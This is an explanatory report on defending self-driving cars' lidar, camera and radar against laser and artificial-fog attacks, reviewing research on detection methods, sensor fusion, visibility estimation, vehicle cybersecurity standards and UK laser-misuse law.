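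Lidar receivers saturate too. Some use pixels made up of many tiny elements, each of which can register only one photon at a time. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, model the share of elements that detect a photon as

share = 1 − exp(−λ/N)

where λ is the expected number of photons and N is the number of elements. If an average of five photons arrive per element, 99.3% of the elements respond. With ten photons per element, almost 100% do, so doubling the light changes the reading by less than 1%. An element also needs a short time to recover after each detection, so a bright reflection from nearby fog can prevent it from detecting a faint echo from a car farther away.

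Fog weakens an echo gradually, and software can recover some faint signals by averaging repeated readings. Averaging reduces random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. If an echo is one fifth as strong as the noise and must be five times as strong to be recovered, the software must average (5 ÷ 0.2)² = 625 readings. At ten scans a second, this takes about a minute, which is far too long for a moving car.

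The car can use other information for a while. A tracker that keeps an object in memory for two seconds covers about 28 metres of driving at 50 km/h, provided the car detected the object before the attack. A map can show where to expect a stop sign, but it won't include a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

Preventing the loss is better, and usually means changing the hardware. The evidence is clearest for optical filters. With an infrared filter in place, an infrared display didn't fool either of two sign classifiers in any of the test pictures. But a filter can't block a visible laser without also blocking colours the camera needs. A lidar's filter has to admit the sensor's own wavelength, so it also admits an attacker's laser of the same wavelength.

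Other sensor changes have less evidence behind them. Random row exposure has worked only in simulation. A strong enough beam could still saturate a camera that captures bright and dark areas at once. Neither timing randomisation nor pulse fingerprinting has stopped every kind of laser flood.

### Keeping the whole lidar signal

An ordinary lidar typically reports only the two or three strongest peaks in each direction, so it may discard a true echo that it received. Full-waveform lidar keeps the entire signal, so software can search it for weaker echoes. A neural network trained on such signals has recovered most of the points hidden by a laser flood.

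Ikeda and colleagues built a dataset of 7,527 real scans to test whether the same approach could work in fog. They set up a full-waveform lidar in a car park, with one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres away, and used a fog machine to put patches of fog between the lidar and the vehicles. The dataset resembles a deliberate attack more closely than most fog datasets do, because the fog lies in front of the vehicles instead of filling the whole scene.

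The researchers compared the strength of each vehicle's echoes with and without fog and sorted the recordings into three levels. They then checked how often the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest peaks in directions where the laser should have hit the vehicle.

| Level | Average echo strength compared with clear air | Vehicle among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% or more | 87.1% |
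| Moderate | 40% to 70% | 65.8% |
| Hard | under 40% | 34.9% |

At the hard level, the vehicle produced the strongest peak in only 11.6% of directions, so a lidar that reports one return per pulse would miss most of the vehicle's surface. Reporting three returns triples the share, but the lidar still misses the vehicle in about two thirds of directions.

Software may not be able to recover all of the other two thirds from the full signal, because some of those echoes may be too faint for any program to find. Ikeda and colleagues used a fog-free recording of the same scene to work out where each echo should be, and marked that position even if the foggy signal had no peak there. They have not yet reported how well any program recovers the missing echoes.

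They intend the real recordings only for testing. For training, they simulated 12,000 more scans, with uneven fog drifting from a source and light scattering several times between droplets. Training on simulated scans and testing on real ones is a demanding and useful test, because training on simulated fog did not help Mohamed and Huang's camera detector in real fog.

Full-waveform lidar also produces far more data. Each scan in the dataset records 700 moments for each of 400 × 512 directions, or about 143 million values, compared with about 614,000 if it stored three distances per direction. Commercial lidars usually process the signal internally and output only the point cloud, so a carmaker could not add this defence through a software update alone. The real recordings also contain no natural fog, and all the vehicles in them were close to the lidar.

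### Comparing sensors to expose forged data

Occlusion checks look for contradictions within a lidar's own point cloud. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare the lidar with a pair of cameras instead. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different horizontal positions. The difference, called disparity, gives the distance:

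distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras ÷ disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object 35 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and one 7 metres away has a disparity of 50. If a laser makes the lidar detect a false obstacle 7 metres away, in front of a wall 35 metres away, the lidar's distance corresponds to a disparity of 50 pixels, but the cameras measure 10.

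Zhang and colleagues convert the lidar's distances into disparities and compare them with the disparities from the cameras at every pixel that has a lidar point. They count a pixel as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. If the share of inconsistent pixels in the whole picture exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

Researchers tested the detection program on 1,000 sets of KITTI recordings with simulated attacks. In most ordinary scenes, fewer than 20% of the compared pixels were inconsistent, while in most attacked scenes more than 25% were. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of ordinary scenes, the program detected an average of 99.89% of attacks. A simpler method that compared only the objects detected by each sensor caught about 65% at best.

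The attacks in these tests were large. The simulated laser spot was about as tall as the camera picture or taller, and the false lidar obstacle was 2.5 metres wide and no more than 10 metres away. An attack on a distant pedestrian would affect far fewer pixels, which could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary inconsistencies. Disparity also changes little at long range. In the same example, an object 50 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels, only 3 less than one at 35 metres, so the program would not count the difference.

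The method can also miss removal attacks, because it compares only pixels that have a lidar distance, and these attacks can leave a sector with none. A flood that replaces true distances with random ones should be easier to detect.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a car that makes this comparison ten times a second, because it means a false alarm about every ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting the threshold above every value in their ordinary scenes, and this still caught 99.46% of attacks. But even if 1,000 scenes produce no false alarms, the true rate could be about 0.3%, or one false alarm about every half minute.

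With more cameras, the program can also identify which sensor is under attack. Take a car with one lidar and three cameras, of which at most one sensor is under attack. The program makes three comparisons, all of which use the left camera as the reference:

| Attacked sensor | Lidar and right camera | Lidar and middle camera | Right and middle cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
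| Lidar | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Right camera | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Middle camera | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Left camera | disagree | disagree | disagree |

Attacks on different sensors cause different combinations of the three comparisons to fail. In tests, the program correctly identified the attacked sensor in 98.15% of cases, and the car could then ignore that sensor and continue with the others. But if fog disturbed several sensors badly enough for all three comparisons to fail, the program would wrongly identify the left camera as the only affected sensor.

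### Measuring visibility and slowing down

A car that can't recover the missing information can at least drive slowly enough for what it can still detect. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, proposes estimating visibility from the fog reflections that other programs delete as noise. The preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, uses the fact that these reflections weaken faster with distance in denser fog:

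log(echo strength) = constant − 2αr

Here r is the distance to the fog that reflects the light, and α is the extinction coefficient. The program fits a straight line to the measurements, takes α from its slope and calculates visibility as 3.912/α. If the reflections weaken by about a third with each metre, α is about 0.21 and visibility is about 19 metres.

Lee tested this with two lidars on the roof of a car on a closed track. Two recordings in heavy fog gave estimates of 17 to 19 metres. In six other scenarios, the car approached a stationary vehicle, which a detector first found at a distance of 27 to 47 metres. Lee reports predicting this distance with an average error of 1.99 metres.

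Lee obtained the 1.99 metres by fitting a statistical model to four quantities, including the formula's result. The formula alone barely did better than a prediction made without any measurement of the fog. In a separate comparison with an instrument that measures fog directly, the typical error was 4.5 metres. The formula also leaves out the lidar's power and the target's reflectivity, both of which affect how far the lidar can detect an object.

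An error of this size affects how fast the car can safely travel. If a car has to stop within distance D, and a is its deceleration and L the delay before it brakes, its highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can travel at about 45 km/h and still stop within the 19 metres it can see ahead. If it can really see only 14.5 metres, the limit is 38 km/h.

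Lee's method suits natural fog better than a fog attack because it measures only the fog between 0.5 and 3 metres from the lidar. If someone released a cloud 10 metres ahead, the air around the sensor could stay clear, and the program might report good visibility. A defence against artificial fog would have to examine the whole lane ahead.

Even a safe stop lets an attacker disrupt traffic, as natural fog did when it halted the Waymo cars in San Francisco. Stopping in a motorway lane can also cause a rear-end collision. The more readily cars stop, the easier it is to disrupt traffic, so operators have a reason to make them less sensitive.

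### A separate obstacle check

A neural network can miss an object even when the lidar has recorded it clearly. To guard against this, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, run a simpler check alongside the network. The check doesn't identify objects. It goes up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates how steeply each point rises from the one below:

angle = arctan(difference in height ÷ horizontal distance)

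On a flat road, the angle is close to zero. If a point is 30 centimetres higher and 40 centimetres farther away than the one below it, the angle is about 37 degrees. A change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle. If the check finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network has missed, the car brakes.

Because the rule is simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the check to find it at a given distance. They then used the same stopping formula to calculate the highest safe speed for that distance. For an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, such as the back of a saloon car, the limit for their simulated car was 64 km/h.

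That figure assumes strong braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. The researchers measured a worst-case computing time of about 0.05 seconds, which lowers the limit by about 1 km/h. A total delay of half a second, including the time the brakes take to respond, would lower it to about 52 km/h.

The researchers tested the check on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, the automatic evaluation counted 163 as missed. The researchers examined these by hand and concluded that the check had found all of them. In 153 cases, the box in the dataset was too large or out of place, and in the other ten, the check had split one vehicle into two. These counts include the same objects in successive frames, so they represent far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

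In simulation, researchers deleted a stationary car from Apollo's list of detected objects. At speeds below the limit, the separate check avoided as many collisions as braking from the start of the run. The check also caused some unnecessary braking, but this had little effect on the self-driving car's speed in a test where the obstacle was in the next lane.

The proof assumes that every laser pulse that hits a solid object within range produces an echo strong enough for the lidar to record, and light and fog attacks often break this assumption. Bansal and colleagues exclude lidar spoofing and acknowledge that fog can also break the assumption. They suggest reducing the assumed range in bad weather, by a factor of 100 in dense fog. A lidar with a 100-metre range would then be assumed to reach only 1 metre. This seems far too pessimistic, since the simulated lidar in FogDrive still reached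 36 metres in fog with 50 metres' visibility. Their rule accounts only for light lost to the air, and not for the way echoes weaken with distance even in clear weather.

The check helps against attacks that confuse a neural network but leave the object's points in place. It can't find an object whose points have disappeared, and a false obstacle doesn't need to look like a car to trigger it.

Even when the lidar records the points, another program may delete them before the check runs, as Autoware's outlier filter did in Tanaka's fog attack. The proof covers only how the check separates obstacles from the ground, not the additional steps that reduce false detections. A separate check therefore needs either data that have not passed through the same filter or a filter that the designers have tested against such attacks.

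### When a second sensor helps

Earlier tests on recorded data had shown that lidar-camera fusion can miss an object when only the lidar is under attack. In their 2025 poster *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues tested whether this leads to crashes. They ran Autoware Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in a simulator and removed lidar points from a car parked in the simulated vehicle's path. They took the removal rates from the track tests by Sato's group.

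The car crashed in all five runs with lidar alone and in all five runs with each of two lidar-camera fusion systems. If both fusion systems have the same crash rate, their ten crashes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 69% or more. All the runs repeated one scenario, so they do not show how often fusion would fail in other traffic.

The cause was an overlap rule like the one Cao's group had examined in Autoware. With the lidar points gone, the software had nothing to match with the camera's box, so it discarded the box even when the camera had correctly detected the car. Autoware's neural networks for three-dimensional detection also needed lidar points. A different fusion rule could have used the camera's detection.

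An invented example shows what such a rule could achieve. Suppose a removal attack makes the lidar miss an object 96% of the time, while radar misses it 10% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor detects the object, it fails to brake only when both miss it:

0.96 × 0.10 = 9.6%

The same rule makes false obstacles more effective. Suppose an injection attack creates a false obstacle in the lidar data 80% of the time, and radar falsely detects one there 1% of the time. The table also includes a camera with the same error rates as the radar, and its figures are for sensors that fail independently.

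| The car brakes if | Misses a real object | Brakes for a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar or radar detects it | 9.6% | 80.2% |
| Lidar and radar both detect it | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| At least two of lidar, radar and camera detect it | 18.3% | 1.6% |

Majority voting is a poor defence in dense fog, because the lidar and camera can fail together and outvote a radar that still works. It looks like a good compromise when an attacker can affect only one sensor.

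The 9.6% figure assumes that the lidar and radar fail independently. If they don't, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 6% to 10%, as long as the two individual rates are correct. In 100 attacks, the lidar misses the object 96 times and the radar misses it 10 times. Both miss it 10 times if the radar fails only when the lidar does, and six times if the radar's failures include the four attacks in which the lidar detects the object.

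A bigger danger is that each sensor's usual error rate is wrong for the situation the attacker chooses. Radar might miss 10% of pedestrians in ordinary traffic but half of those standing beside a parked car. If the attacker waits for such a pedestrian, the joint failure rate could rise to 0.96 × 0.50 = 48%. A carmaker would need to test the sensors together under attack, because multiplying their everyday error rates could greatly underestimate the joint failure rate.

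The car could also respond in stages, slowing when one sensor detects an obstacle and braking hard only when a second sensor confirms it or the car gets too close to wait. A single false obstacle could still slow traffic, but it would be less likely to cause an emergency stop.

### What the standards require

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to show that each type of vehicle is protected before it can be approved, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

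The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person (EUR-Lex, 2025). A laser aimed at a camera fits that definition. VicOne's *What is UN R155?* also lists attacks on sensors among the typical risks from a vehicle's external connections. In June 2023, the UN forum responsible for the regulation adopted clearer explanations and examples of spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). However, "spoofing" can also mean forging electronic messages, so this change is not by itself evidence of a rule about laser light.

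A manufacturer can meet a duty to manage risks by assessing sensor attacks and adopting countermeasures, without having to show that its lidar withstands a laser flood of a particular strength. If a countermeasure listed in the regulation is not technically feasible for a vehicle type first approved before July 2024, the manufacturer must provide another appropriate one, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

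The carmaker is mainly responsible, even if another company makes the lidar. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, and they must identify risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to them. A carmaker could therefore require pulse fingerprinting or an infrared filter in its contracts.

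Manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, to meet the regulation. The standard sets out a process for assessing and treating cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, but leaves the choice of technical defences to the manufacturer. A carmaker following it would have to judge how feasible a laser attack is and how much harm it could do, so the realism of published experiments can affect what protection a car gets.

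Poor visibility falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot handle the situation. Lee interprets Clause 7 as requiring developers to specify the conditions that trigger such hazards, such as visibility below a set number of metres. On that reading, ISO 21448 covers both natural fog and fog released by an attacker, but the latter is also a cybersecurity matter. The car may receive the same sensor data in both cases, so it makes little sense for separate teams to design the response.

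### Laser laws and cars without drivers

Laws against laser misuse generally aim to protect the people who control vehicles. In the United Kingdom, the *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* makes it an offence to direct a laser beam towards a vehicle that is moving or ready to move if the beam dazzles or distracts, or is likely to dazzle or distract, "a person with control ...". The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

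The Act covers any vehicle used for travel by land, water or air, including driverless cars. However, it doesn't define who is in control of a car, as it does for aircraft (including anyone on board who monitors the controls) and ships (including anyone engaged in navigation). A driver supervising an assistance system would probably count, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to dazzle. A court might treat a remote operator as having control, though the beam would hit the car's camera and not the operator's eyes.

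Even with a driver on board, many of the attacks would be hard to prosecute under this Act. Infrared laser pulses aimed at a lidar are invisible, so they are unlikely to dazzle or distract anyone in the ordinary sense. An infrared laser aimed at a traffic sign isn't directed towards the vehicle. The Act defines a laser beam as coherent light, which excludes ordinary lamps and LEDs, and it doesn't cover artificial fog.

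Parliament could have made the offence broader. UK Parliament's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* (2018), a list of papers on the bill, includes a February 2018 letter about an amendment to remove the requirement that the laser dazzle or distract. The final Act kept that requirement, without which aiming a laser at an empty driverless car could have been an offence whether or not anyone was in control. Prosecutors may still use more general offences, such as criminal damage if a laser burns a sensor, or causing danger to road users.
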